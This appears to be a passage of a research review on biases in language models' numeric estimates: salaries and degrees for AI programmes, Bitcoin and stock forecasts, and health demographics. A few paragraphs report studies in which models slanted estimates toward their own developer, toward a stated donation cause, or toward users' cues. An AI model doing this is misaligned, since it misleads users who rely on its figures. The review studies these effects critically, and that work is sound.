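It is not entirely clear which wage the researchers used. They name the prevailing wage as the outcome, but they kept only records that list the employer's offered pay as a single figure, which would make more sense if offered pay was the outcome. If they did use offered pay, the objection would be much weaker, because employers can offer more than the prevailing wage and the extra could include a real premium for AI skills. Even then, the figures might not represent the wider market. The Department found that the average H-1B offer was about $10,191 below the survey average for similar occupations, though it says experience and location may explain part of the difference.

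Payroll data with exact job titles and total pay would show how much more jobs with AI titles actually pay. The study supports the claim that models give higher salaries for these titles, but without such data it is uncertain whether the models overstate or understate the real difference, and by how much.

### Degrees awarded by AI programmes

The test on degrees avoids this problem because the true value is a count of awards, not a wage set by a formula. Trabelsi and colleagues used a federal database of what US colleges award each year. They compared programmes in the official category "Artificial Intelligence" with programmes in 15 neighbouring categories, including computer science, information technology and computer security.

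A programme-year is one programme at one college, for one level of award, in one year. The researchers matched AI and non-AI programme-years on year, award level, region, the college's size and type of control, whether a record existed for the previous year, and the approximate number of awards in that record. The final set had 304 AI and 304 non-AI programme-years from 2022 to 2024.

The prompt included the previous year's count, so the models did not have to rely on memory alone. A model could often come close by repeating that number. The test therefore partly measures how much growth the models predict.

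A percentage error is impossible to calculate when the true count is zero, so the researchers used

e_im = log((1 + ŷ_im) / (1 + y_i))

where ŷ_im is the estimated number of awards and y_i is the actual number. They averaged the errors across models and fitted a regression that compared programmes within matched blocks and adjusted for the exact count in the previous year. If β is the extra error for AI programmes, the relative overestimation is 100 × (exp(β) − 1).

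The result was 28.47%, with a 95% confidence interval of 12.80% to 46.32%. For example, if a non-AI programme made 9 awards and a model estimated 10, the ratio after adding one to each count would be 11/10, or 1.10. For an AI programme that also made 9 awards, the ratio would be 1.10 × 1.2847, or about 1.41, so the model's estimate would be about 13 awards.

The 28% is hard to interpret because 209 of the 608 programme-years (34%) had no awards. On this measure, an estimate of 4 awards for a programme that made none counts as much as an estimate of 504 for a programme that made 100, because both ratios equal 5. Overestimates of only a few awards at very small programmes could therefore produce much of the 28%. Dropping the zeros would distort the sample in another way, because the models also had to estimate whether a programme made any awards. It would be useful to report the errors as numbers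 of awards too.

The overestimation may also arise because AI programmes were more often new. A college can enrol many students in a new degree years before anyone graduates, and a model that doesn't account for this delay would overestimate the number of graduates. Among the candidates for matching, 73% of AI programme-years had a record for the previous year, compared with 93% of the others. The matching took this into account, but when the researchers kept only programme-years with such a record, the overestimation fell by about half, to 14.57%. The interval for that figure barely excludes zero, running from 0.28% to 30.89%.

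The relative overestimation was larger in comparisons with computer science programmes alone (38.94%) and between programmes at the same college (32.56%), but both samples were small and their intervals wide. It also varied by year: it was 54.49% in 2024, but the estimates of 17.65% for 2022 and 7.69% for 2023 could be due to chance.

The models differed much more on degrees than on salaries. The table gives the extra error for AI in each test, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

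| Model | Salaries, percentage points | Degrees, relative overestimation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 18.9 (16.4 to 21.4) | 26% (7 to 47) |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 8.8 (7.0 to 10.5) | 74% (45 to 108) |
| Grok 4.3 | 8.1 (5.9 to 10.4) | 9% (−4 to 24) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.0 (6.2 to 9.8) | 92% (62 to 126) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.4 (5.5 to 9.2) | 12% (−3 to 28) |
| Qwen3-235B | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) | 10% (−8 to 32) |
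| Gemma-4-31B | 5.8 (4.2 to 7.5) | 22% (3 to 45) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 5.6 (3.9 to 7.3) | 7% (−5 to 22) |
| Granite-4.1-30B | 5.0 (3.1 to 6.9) | 23% (7 to 42) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.6 (3.0 to 6.3) | 55% (31 to 82) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.6 (3.0 to 6.2) | 13% (−2 to 30) |

Only six of the 11 intervals for degrees exclude zero. Without Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral-Medium-3.5, the overall figure falls to 18.84%.

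The models with the largest salary gaps are mostly not those that overestimate AI degrees the most, although they should be if one general tendency to favour AI caused both results. The rank correlation between the two columns, which the paper does not report, is only 0.20, and with 11 models that is indistinguishable from zero. The two tests may therefore measure different things, such as how the models estimate pay in one case and how they project growth in the other.

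### The January version

Trabelsi and colleagues published an earlier version in January 2026, with 17 older models. It reached the same broad conclusion by somewhat different methods.

| | January 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Salary records | 2,000, from fiscal year 2024 | 2,004, from fiscal years 2023 to 2025 |
| Blocks matched on | Occupation, state, industry, full-time status | The same, plus year and wage level |
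| Labels for job titles | Yes or no, from a small model | Scores from 0 to 100, with an expert check |
| Other tests | Recommendations, internal representations | Recommendations, title swap, degrees |

Matching on wage level was important because the AI jobs in a block could otherwise have been more senior than the others. But it also made the objection about prevailing wages more serious, since jobs with the same occupation and level have nearly the same official wage.

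In the January version, the commercial models recommended AI more strongly than the open ones and had a larger salary gap. In the October version, this difference was gone. The title swap raised estimates by 9.54% in the four closed models and by 10.54% in the seven open ones. The salary gaps in the table above average 7.0 points for closed models and 7.8 for open ones. The January version suggested that commercial post-training might reward answers that present AI as a safe, modern choice. The October results give less reason to single out commercial models. However, the two versions tested different models, and open models also go through post-training.

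In the January version, the researchers also examined how 12 open models represent phrases internally. A model represents each phrase as a long list of numbers, and they measured how similar the lists for phrases such as "the leading academic discipline" were to the lists for the names of 14 fields. "Artificial Intelligence" was the closest match on average, whether the phrase was positive, negative or neutral. They suggested that AI acts as a default example of a field in the models, which would make the models more likely to mention it.

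The full ranking gives a reason for doubt that the researchers do not discuss. Earth science, which is hardly a heavily promoted topic, came second. For all three kinds of phrase, the six fields with two-word names, which also include computer science and three kinds of engineering, ranked above all eight fields with one-word names, such as physics and economics. The measure may therefore have reflected the form of the names more than the importance of the fields. It also did not involve numeric estimates, and the October version replaced it with the test on degrees.

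### Possible causes

Favourable text about AI is a plausible cause of the high estimates, but unslanted text could also produce them. Job advertisements and salary surveys may accurately report high pay for AI specialists, and a model that learned from them would give higher salaries for AI titles. To tell these causes apart, researchers could search a public corpus, such as the one used to train the OLMo models, for salaries stated next to AI titles and compare them with payroll data. Trabelsi and colleagues did not trace the numeric bias to a corpus. They cite a companion study, *Where do LLMs learn to recommend AI?*, whose title mentions recommendations but not numbers. In October 2026 it was anonymous and under review.

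A chatbot's identity as an AI could also affect its estimates. Tice and colleagues showed that stories about AI systems can change how a model acts, but they tested choices, not estimates. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the chance that the "AI bubble" will pop within five years. In the prompt, a user mentioned a possible investment in an AI company, and the researchers changed only the company's name. Claude models gave a lower chance when the company was Anthropic, their developer. GPT models showed no such preference for OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a slightly higher chance when the company was Google.

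A second test mostly rules out the possibility that mentioning an investment led models to consider the named company's prospects. The prompt quoted a sceptical tweet that tagged one company, then asked how likely any company was to reach human-level AI with language models. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 again gave higher probabilities when the tweet tagged Anthropic.

A bias towards a model's own developer is unlikely to explain the salary results, however. The salary gap was positive in GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.5 Flash too, although the GPT and Gemini models that Betley and colleagues tested showed no bias towards their developers on these two questions. In a separate grading task, OpenAI's coding agent gave higher scores to answers labelled as an OpenAI model's than to answers labelled as Anthropic's, but only on one of two datasets. The experiment by Betley and colleagues did not test whether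 models favour AI in general rather than one company.

Another of their tests shows that a preference can change a model's estimates even on subjects unrelated to AI. They asked models to estimate quantities such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes, and added that a good cause would receive a donation if the answer fell on one side of a threshold. With no preference, half of the answers should fall on that side. For the most biased models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 90% did, compared with 58% for GPT-5.6. A model that had come to favour AI might similarly give higher numbers about AI, regardless of the salary figures in its training text.

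Such preferences could come from post-training. Parikh tracked brand choices through the training of three open models. Even before post-training, the models tended to complete sentences of advice with the brands that chatbots now recommend. The largest change came from training on pairs of better and worse answers. This made the models 11 to 24 percentage points more likely to choose the recommended brand over the best-known one, although the pairs contained almost no brand comparisons. Post-training can therefore change a model's judgment of something that the post-training data barely mentions.

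But post-training tended to favour brands that had been less obvious choices for the models, whereas AI is among the most obvious answers to a question about promising fields. If post-training affected topics in the same way, it might reduce the preference for AI. Which AI assistants the models recommended also depended on who developed the models. Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of answers, compared with 15% for other companies' models. None of these results concern numeric estimates.

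Post-training can also make models more sensitive to hints in a prompt. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that before post-training, models almost never followed misleading cues, such as an answer suggested by the user. Post-training made the internal signal behind this behaviour three to five times stronger. However, the finding is only loosely comparable to the effect of AI job titles, because a job title is a legitimate clue to pay.

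Researchers could help separate these causes by repeating the title swap on an open model at each stage of its training. A 10% response to AI titles before post-training would point to the training text. If the response appeared only later, the cause would more likely be post-training or the model's identity as an AI, and swapping in "blockchain engineer" could help tell those two apart.

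## Cryptocurrency and investment questions

A chatbot might favour AI because it is one, but that should not affect its answers about cryptocurrency, digital money that computers track on a shared ledger instead of in a bank's accounts. Researchers could also check a model's numbers about cryptocurrency against public records of prices and returns. But most research on the subject asks models to choose between assets rather than estimate figures. The best-known test also told the models to choose as autonomous AI agents, so their identity as AIs could again explain their answers.

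### How often models choose Bitcoin

The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Which money do AI agents prefer?* (2026) reports 9,072 answers from 36 models. The models chose Bitcoin, the best-known cryptocurrency, in 48.3% of the answers. They chose stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to keep the same value as a currency such as the dollar, in 33.2%, and ordinary currency or bank money in 8.9%. Bitcoin's share was 79.1% for questions about storing value over several years and 36.0% for questions about everyday payments, where stablecoins came first.

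The Bitcoin Policy Institute advocates policies to "support Bitcoin's growth". Citation Needed's *Bitcoin Policy Institute* describes it as the centre of a lobbying network. The institute's advocacy does not make the counts wrong, but the wording of the test favoured Bitcoin. According to the institute's *Methodology*, the prompt described each model as an autonomous AI agent managing its own resources. It also listed properties to consider, including "censorship resistance" and "counterparty risk", which is the risk that a bank or other institution fails to pay. Bitcoin's supporters often praise it for resisting censorship and avoiding counterparty risk.

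No prompt named Bitcoin, but some of the 28 scenarios ruled out its main rivals. One required savings not tied to any country's monetary policy or banking system, which excludes every national currency. Some models gave reasons that would not apply to a human user. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, preferred Bitcoin to a bank because an AI agent has no legal personhood. The institute acknowledges that the framing may have influenced the results.

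The totals also depend on which models the institute tested and how it grouped the answers. The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Models* lists 12 models from Anthropic and five from OpenAI. The Anthropic models chose Bitcoin 68.0% of the time on average, and the OpenAI models 25.9%. If each of the six companies counted equally, Bitcoin's share would be 43.8%. The institute also reports that 91% of answers favoured digital money over traditional currency. Gizmodo's *AI Agents Love to Hold Bitcoin and Spend Stablecoins, Study Finds* pointed out that this result looks very different if stablecoins count as part of the traditional system. Stablecoins and ordinary money together made up 42% of the answers.

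Successive models from the same company sometimes differed greatly. Claude Opus 4.5 chose Bitcoin in 91.3% of its answers and Opus 4.6 in 76.6%. The share fell further between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, from 88.5% to 52.0%. Sonnet 4.5 never chose ordinary money, but Sonnet 4.6 did in 27.0% of its answers. The institute suggests that the training data or post-training changed, but the cause is unknown. Web coverage of Bitcoin seems unlikely to have changed enough between the two Sonnet releases to explain such a large drop.

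These answers are choices rather than numeric estimates, so they have no signed error and do not show whether a model knows Bitcoin's past returns.

### How the question changes the ranking

In *Auditing Asset-Specific Preferences in Financial Large Language Models*, Wu (2026) asked nine models to rank eight assets for different purposes. The assets were cash, bank deposits, US Treasury bills (short-term government debt), gold, Bitcoin, Ethereum, a stock index fund and housing. Random ranking would give Bitcoin an average rank of 4.5.

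| Purpose in the prompt | Bitcoin's mean rank out of 8 | Share of rankings with Bitcoin in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve asset | 6.11 | 2.2% |
| Store of value | 5.38 | 24.7% |
| Reliable money | 5.01 | 9.0% |
| Medium of exchange | 3.57 | 57.8% |
| Portfolio diversifier | 3.10 | 65.5% |
| Investment return | 3.02 | 77.3% |
| Crisis or capital controls | 1.51 | 96.6% |
| Autonomous economic agent | 1.20 | 100% |

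The institute's models chose Bitcoin as a store of value four times out of five, whereas Wu's models usually ranked it in the bottom half. The two tests used different models and formats, but giving the models the role of an AI agent probably accounts for much of the difference, since that role put Bitcoin near the top in Wu's test too. In a separate test of 11 models, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all ranked Bitcoin first among assets to hold for ten years. But the same models always picked Treasury bills when they had to choose between those and Bitcoin.

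A fixed tendency to favour Bitcoin cannot explain rankings that change this much with the question. The models may instead have learned which purposes people associate with Bitcoin. They could have learned some of those associations from promotional text, but also from accurate text, since people do use Bitcoin to get around capital controls.

### Whether the name "Bitcoin" matters

Wu also tested whether models respond to Bitcoin's name or to its properties. The prompts described each asset by eight yes-or-no properties, such as whether a government backs it and whether its supply is fixed. In some prompts, Wu replaced all the names with labels such as "Instrument 1", swapped the properties of Bitcoin and Treasury bills, or did both. In another version, Wu kept Bitcoin's properties but gave it an invented name, "Bitstone". In every version, the models ranked the assets by how reliable they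 are as money. The averages below, which the paper does not report, come from its results for each of the nine models.

| Asset in the prompt | Average rank out of 8 |
|---|---|
| "Bitcoin" with its own properties | 4.95 |
| Numbered asset with Bitcoin's properties | 5.36 |
| "Bitstone" with Bitcoin's properties | 5.45 |
| "Bitcoin" with the properties of Treasury bills | 4.47 |
| Numbered asset with the properties of Treasury bills | 3.22 |

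Bitcoin ranked only half a place above Bitstone, which no model had read about. The gap should have been much larger if models simply gave famous things higher values. Eight of the nine models ranked Bitcoin slightly higher, so the name may have a small effect, but the properties mattered much more. Among the numbered assets, the one with the properties of Treasury bills ranked two places higher than the one with Bitcoin's.

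When the prompt gave it the properties of Treasury bills, Bitcoin ranked worse (4.47) than a numbered asset with the same description (3.22). The models apparently combined the description with information about Bitcoin from their training, which lowered its ranking. These results are evidence against a simple fame effect, although AI job titles did raise models' salary estimates.

The test is less informative about slant. It supplied the properties that a model would normally have to recall, and it covered only reliable money, a use for which promotion seems to have helped Bitcoin little. Promotion could also have led the models to favor certain properties, such as a fixed supply. Bitstone would then benefit as much as Bitcoin, and changing the name would not reveal the effect.

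### Changing a model's internal representation of Bitcoin

Wu then examined the internal activity of one open model, Gemma 3 27B, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity down into thousands of simpler patterns called features. One feature responded almost exclusively to text about Bitcoin. Wu strengthened or weakened this feature while the model divided a budget among nine assets for 324 hypothetical investors.

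With the feature unchanged, the model put an average of 8.5% of the money into Bitcoin. Strengthening it raised this share by 5.2 percentage points, and weakening it lowered the share by 4.6 points. The extra Bitcoin mostly replaced other cryptocurrencies, since the total share of cryptocurrency rose by only 1.3 points. None of 50 randomly chosen features had as large an effect.

Wu's experiment is causal evidence that a model's internal representation of Bitcoin can affect its financial advice, but it does not show that training coverage produced the preference or that the model relies on this feature in normal use. The result may also be specific to certain models. In the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, a similar feature affected choices between assets little more than random features did. Because a portfolio share is a recommendation, the experiment did not test whether the model's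 estimates of Bitcoin's returns would change.

### Optimism about unnamed stocks

Models' forecasts for an investment can be too optimistic even when the prompt doesn't name it. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o ten years of monthly returns for an unnamed stock. The model forecast the next month's return with an 80% interval.

The average of 485 such forecasts was 2.0%. The past returns in the prompts averaged 1.38% a month, and the stocks went on to return an average of 1.12%. The average forecast was therefore 45% higher than the past average and 79% higher than the actual one, although only the first difference was statistically significant. The model's mean forecast for the average monthly return over the next ten years was 4.11%. At a steady 4.11% a month, an investment would grow about 126-fold in ten years, compared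 with about fivefold at 1.38%.

GPT-4o's intervals were too narrow. They contained the actual return 69.3% of the time, whereas a range from the 10th to the 90th percentile of each stock's past returns contained it 78.0% of the time. Returns were above GPT-4o's interval in 19.3% of cases and below it in 11.4%. GPT-4o therefore underestimated how often a stock would make a very large gain, even though it overestimated the average return. In an earlier survey, executives' 80% intervals for the stock market contained the actual return only 36% of the time.

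The model also extrapolated, predicting that recent trends would continue. In 1,283 contests, it ranked ten stocks by expected performance in the following week, based on their returns in the previous 12 weeks. It gave the most weight to recent weeks and favoured stocks that had just risen. But recent winners in these data tended to do worse the next week, so the rankings were slightly less accurate than random ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro extrapolated in much the same way when Chen and colleagues asked them to forecast the whole stock market.

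Telling GPT-4o to reason step by step or avoid human biases did not remove its optimism about returns. Changing the format of the data had more effect, and the model's forecasts fell below the past average when it was given a chart of prices instead of returns.

Chen and colleagues suggest that models learn investors' habits from financial writing, but they did not test this. Coverage of a particular company cannot explain the errors, because the model had no information identifying the company. The same habits could produce a high forecast for a cryptocurrency that has just risen, whether or not anyone promoted it.

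### Forecasts for Chinese companies

The study that comes closest to linking news coverage with wrong investment numbers covers company shares, not cryptocurrency. *When LLMs Go Abroad* (Cao, Wang and Yi, 2026) compared forecasts from an American model, ChatGPT 4.1, and a Chinese one, DeepSeek R1, for 4,978 companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. Each model received a company's name and ticker symbol and forecast the company's share price and earnings per share for 31 December 2024, about six months after the models' training data ended.

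ChatGPT's price forecasts were on average 2.42 yuan higher than DeepSeek's, and its absolute errors were 12.3% larger. Cao and colleagues do not report signed errors, but their averages imply that ChatGPT's forecasts were about 14% too high on average and DeepSeek's about 1% too high. Individual forecasts were much less accurate than these averages suggest. DeepSeek's missed by about 8.8 yuan on average, when the average share price was 19.28 yuan.

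ChatGPT's earnings forecasts were also higher, by 0.40 yuan per share, and less accurate. However, the reported size of the earnings errors is hard to believe, because it implies that DeepSeek's forecasts were off by an average of about 2.7 yuan per share when average earnings were about 0.59 yuan.

To find out whether news coverage could explain the difference, the researchers counted articles in databases of American and Chinese financial news. The average company had 1.68 American articles and 26.93 Chinese ones. For each company, they measured the gap in negative coverage as

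gap = (C − U) / (C + U)

where C is the number of negative articles in Chinese outlets and U is the number in American outlets. Nine Chinese articles and one American article give a gap of 0.8. They calculated the gap in positive coverage in the same way.

ChatGPT was more optimistic than DeepSeek when the bad news about a company was mainly in Chinese. ChatGPT's price forecast was about 3 yuan higher when all the negative coverage was in Chinese outlets, and about 0.7 yuan lower when all the positive coverage was. Missing information would produce this reversal, but a bias towards well-known companies would not. The pattern also fits the hypothesis that a model's estimates follow the slant of its training text.

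The researchers then changed the conditions to see what would remove the difference.

| Condition | ChatGPT's average price forecast minus DeepSeek's |
|---|---|
| Original test | +2.42 yuan |
| Newer US model, GPT-5 nano, instead of ChatGPT 4.1 | +1.66 yuan |
| Prompts in Mandarin | +1.52 yuan |
| Web search turned on for both models | +0.53 yuan |
| Summaries of Chinese news in both models' prompts | −0.80 yuan (not distinguishable from zero) |

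The news summaries lowered ChatGPT's forecasts by about 3.2 yuan but had almost no effect on DeepSeek's, as one would expect if DeepSeek had already learned much of that news. The two models' forecasts did not differ significantly for 5,844 American companies, which both models had probably read about in English.

ChatGPT might also have given higher numbers for Chinese companies in general. To check this, Cao and colleagues invented 100 companies with Chinese-sounding names, so neither model could have had any information about them. The two models' forecasts did not differ significantly. This makes a general tendency less likely, but a test with only 100 companies could have missed a modest difference.

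The study supports a link between the news available to a model and the numbers it gives, but the researchers could not see either model's training text and used news databases as a stand-in. They conclude that the Chinese news was missing from ChatGPT's training, not just poorly learned, because adding it to the prompt closed the whole gap. That conclusion is uncertain, since text in a prompt may override what a model has learned. They also did not compare the real summaries with unrelated or neutral text.

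The errors in this study came from missing news, not from promotion. But a heavily promoted coin that gets little critical coverage would create a similar imbalance in the training text, and a model trained mostly on good news about the coin would probably give a high estimate.

### How far models lean the same way

If training text causes a model's preferences, models that learned from similar text should share some of them. For *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for investment advice, using 16,200 prompts that varied the budget, risk tolerance and other details. Microsoft was among the three stocks that received the most money from each model, and Apple was among the top two for six of them. Qwen-Plus put 31.57% of its stock investments into Apple.

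Otherwise the models' choices varied widely. The two most similar lists of recommended stocks overlapped by only 0.39, where 1 would mean identical lists. One model named 278 stocks and another 2,961.

Zhi and colleagues suggest that heavy media coverage causes the preference for large companies, but they did not measure coverage. Apple and Microsoft are also among the world's most valuable companies, so an index fund would invest heavily in them too. The study measured bias with the Gini index, which is zero only if a model recommends every product equally, so even the index fund would look biased. *Your AI, Not Your View* (2025) instead uses hypothetical cases with balanced arguments for and against an investment, so a model with no preference should favour neither side.

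When the models divided money among stocks, mutual funds, savings and cryptocurrencies, all seven gave cryptocurrencies the smallest share. Years of promotion evidently did not lead them to recommend these heavily to ordinary investors. The models may have learned from warnings about the risks, or post-training may have made their financial advice more cautious.

In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) found much closer agreement in daily trading signals. From February to November 2026, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek gave separate calls on 24 large US-listed stocks, most of them in technology. When all three made a call on the same stock, all three calls were "Buy" 97.0% of the time in calm markets and 95.6% after the market had fallen.

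Three models are more useful than one only if they make different mistakes. Zhang measured this with the average correlation ρ between their errors and the formula

effective number of models = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

If ρ were 0, the three models would count as three independent sources. The measured correlation was 0.96, so they count as 3 / 2.92, or 1.03, independent models. Their majority answer was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% that Zhang calculates for three independent models of the same accuracy.

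Zhang's method of counting calls exaggerates the agreement between the models. Zhang did not count "Hold" as a call, so a stock dropped out of the comparison on any day when at least one model gave that answer. DeepSeek gave "Sell" in 27.5% of all its calls, far more often than the unanimous figures suggest. The high correlation also results largely from the unanimity, because three models that all give "Buy" must all be right or all be wrong.

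The models may share this optimism because they learned from similar text, but they could also reach the same call from the same current information about a stock. Zhang did not include a matched group of less promoted stocks, so the results don't show whether the models favor technology stocks or tend to say "Buy" in general. The unanimous calls were right more often than the stocks rose overall, by 8.6 percentage points in calm markets and 7.0 after a fall, so the shared optimism was not simply an error.

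### The missing test of cryptocurrency numbers

Of these studies, the ones on cryptocurrency measure preferences and the ones on numbers concern stocks. None compares a model's estimate of a cryptocurrency's price or return with the actual figure, and none isolates promotional coverage as the cause of a wrong number.

Anyone testing a model on investment returns would have to specify which return they mean. Suppose an invented coin starts the year at $100, peaks at $300 and ends at $150. Investors buy 100 coins at the start and 900 at the peak, and nobody sells. The coin has gained 50% over the year, but its buyers have spent $280,000 on coins now worth $150,000, a loss of 46%. Promoters would quote the 50% gain. A model that gave the same figure when asked for the buyers' return would be wrong by 96 percentage points, even though 50% is the correct return for the coin.

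Researchers could ask both questions about coins of similar size, age and volatility that have had different amounts of promotion. If promotion raises the estimates, the errors should be more positive for the heavily promoted coins, especially on the question about buyers, because few pages report buyers' results. Researchers could also give a model the same price history under the names of a promoted coin, an obscure coin and an ordinary stock, and ask each time for a forecast with a 90% interval. The optimism that Chen and colleagues found would affect all three forecasts, so it could not explain a difference between them.

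## Health and diet figures

Unlike the studies of investment advice, *Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024), an early health study, could examine the models' training text directly. It counted how often words for each of 89 diseases appeared in the Pile, a public training corpus, near words for six racial or ethnic groups and three genders. It also had official statistics to compare with the models' output.

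### Diseases in a training corpus

Official rates by group were readily available for only 15 of the diseases. For each one, the researchers ranked the groups by official rate, by how often they were mentioned near the disease, and by the average score a model gave to ten sentences such as "Diabetes patients are usually Hispanic in America". The table shows the figures for diabetes.

| Group | Mentions near diabetes in the Pile | Official rate per 10,000 people | Rank from Llama 3 70B |
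|---|---|---|---|
| White | 129,358 | 860 | 2 |
| Black | 73,293 | 1,310 | 3 |
| Asian | 28,723 | 1,140 | 1 |
| Hispanic | 24,370 | 1,320 | 5 |
| Indigenous | 13,062 | 2,350 | 4 |

To compare two rankings, the researchers used Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Five groups make ten pairs. The Pile and the official rates put only one pair in the same order, Black above Asian, so Kendall's τ is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8. Between Llama 3 and the official rates, τ is −0.6.

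In the Pythia and Mamba models, which were trained only on the Pile, average agreement with the official rates was close to zero at every model size. Across a wider set of models and languages, it ranged from −0.73 to 0.33, with a median of −0.05.

The paper's introduction reports that the models' scores align with the skewed corpus, but the detailed results are less clear. White was the most mentioned racial group for 87 of the 89 diseases, but the models often put Black first, and the paper calls the match for the top group "generally poor". The models' gender rankings were closer to the corpus than to the official rates, but larger models followed the corpus less closely. Agreement with the corpus was also no better for diseases that it mentioned more often. These results are only weak evidence that mention counts determine what a model associates with a disease.

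The comparison with official rates has another problem that the paper does not discuss. A sentence about who diabetes patients "usually" are describes each group's share of the patients, not its rate of disease. Suppose a population is 60% white and 1% Indigenous. At the rates in the table, 10,000 people would include 516 white patients and about 24 Indigenous ones. A model that ranked white first would complete the sentence correctly but be wrong by the study's measure. The Pile may mention white patients most often because there are more of them, although its counts also include phrases such as "white blood cells", which the researchers could not filter out.

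The gender results are hard to interpret too. Men had the higher official rate for nine of the 15 diseases, so a model that always ranked men first would score (9 − 6)/15 = 0.20, and one that always ranked women first would score −0.20. Both values recur throughout the results, so many models apparently ranked the same gender first regardless of the disease.

Post-training did not correct the rankings. In English, the original Llama 2 70B ranked Black people first for 70 of the 89 diseases and the chat version did so for 86, although the paper's text reports that every post-training method reduced this preference. Agreement with the official racial rates stayed at −0.17. Agreement with the official gender rates rose from −0.60 to 0.33 in English but fell from 0.07 to −0.60 in Chinese. The language of the sentences affected the racial rankings more than post-training did. Both versions ranked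 white people first for all 89 diseases in Chinese and Black people first for all 89 in Spanish.

In the same data, how often a disease is mentioned is only weakly related to how common it is. The Pile mentions heart attacks near words for white people 8.5 times as often as deafness, but in the official figures deafness is 4.7 times as common as heart attacks among white Americans. The paper does not report the rank correlation between these mentions and the official rates for white people, but across the 15 diseases it is only about 0.3. This mismatch resembles the skew in news coverage of causes of death and could lead a model to overestimate how common heart attacks are, but *Cross-Care* scored sentences and did not ask models for rates.

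### Invented patients

Later studies asked models to describe typical patients and counted the groups that appeared. The difference between a group's share of these patients and its true share is a signed error in percentage points. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) reports that a small OLMo model described 69% of its patients with sarcoidosis (an inflammatory disease) as Black, when the true share is about 37.6%. The model described 74% of its hepatitis B patients as Asian, when the true share is 21.1%.

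Reasoning before answering did not make the figures more accurate. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 36,000 patient descriptions for 18 conditions from o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. o3-mini overstated the share of Black patients by a median of 44 percentage points and DeepSeek-R1 by 31, while the older GPT-4 had overstated it by 15 in an earlier study. The two reasoning models also exaggerated the share of whichever gender was in the majority.

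One reason may be that each prompt asked for a single patient. If 60% of patients are women and a model always describes the most typical patient, all of its patients will be women. In a sample of 20 answers, DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning described a condition as "more prevalent in" some group but cited no figures. A group with a higher rate of a condition can still be a minority of the patients who have it. The models might have given the right percentage if asked for it. Docking and colleagues did not examine any training text.

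Training on different text changes such patterns. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) compared models trained on a health corpus with models trained on general web text. It found that they had different biases in which patients they would prescribe opioids to, but described the differences as often unpredictable.

### Disputed health claims

The best evidence on slant in health text comes from *Diagnosing our datasets* (Jia, Sontag and Agrawal, 2025). They took 12 disputed or debunked claims, searched public training corpora for documents that mentioned both halves of a claim close together, and had GPT-4o label a sample as supporting the claim, opposing it or neither. The table shows the results for four of the claims in Dolma, the training corpus of the OLMo model they tested.

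| Claim | Supporting share of documents that took a side | Estimated number of supporting documents |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines cause autism | 31% | 46,000 |
| Gerson therapy, a diet-based treatment, works against cancer | 52% | 7,200 |
| Fluoride in water causes cancer | 61% | 5,000 |
| Magnet therapy works against arthritis | 66% | 330 |

The claims about fluoride and magnets had the highest shares of supporting documents, and none of the three models with public training text denied either claim. The magnet claim had less than a hundredth as many supporting documents as the claim about vaccines and autism. Across all 12 claims, the models' tendency to endorse a claim correlated at 0.28 with the share of supporting documents and at −0.20 with their number.

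One would expect this pattern if models reproduce the mix of documents in their training text, as in the example of the invented asset. But with only 12 claims, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. The models were also small and are now old.

Jia and colleagues found that the volume of text mattered more when models explained medical abbreviations. Models tended to be more accurate on abbreviations that were mentioned more often with their meanings, with correlations of 0.56 to 0.72. Text about abbreviations is rarely promotional, so the repeated mentions mostly give the correct meaning.

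The wording of the question also had a large effect. Four general-purpose models supported a claim in 10% of answers when the researchers asked whether there was any evidence for it, and in 31% when they asked how the supposed effect works, which assumes that it exists.

### Chatbots on diets and supplements

Chatbots have answered nutrition questions poorly in some tests. In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok ten questions in each of five fields. Expert raters judged 49.6% of the answers problematic, including 19.6% that were highly problematic, according to HealthDay's *chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026). HealthDay's *ai health advice could do more harm than good study warns* reports that the chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and struggled with nutrition, athletic performance and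 stem cells.

The researchers designed the questions to push the models towards misinformation, as Patient Safety Learning's *generative artificial intelligence driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026) explains, so these figures do not show how often chatbots mislead people in everyday use. The researchers pointed to forums and social media among the chatbots' sources as a possible cause. But vaccines also attract a lot of misinformation, and the chatbots answered questions about them well. Official rebuttals in the training text or cautious post-training could explain that.

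Other tests have been more favourable. *Comparative analysis of AI on human nutrition knowledge* reports that ChatGPT-4 often matched or beat dietetics students on parts of a standard questionnaire. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Support Dietetic Practice* reviews a 2023 study in which ChatGPT's advice on which foods suit a ketogenic diet, a popular diet very low in carbohydrate, overlapped with dietitians' advice 80.7% of the time. Few studies have examined ChatGPT's answers about supplements, according to *Validity and reliability of ChatGPT's responses on dietary supplements in Japan*.

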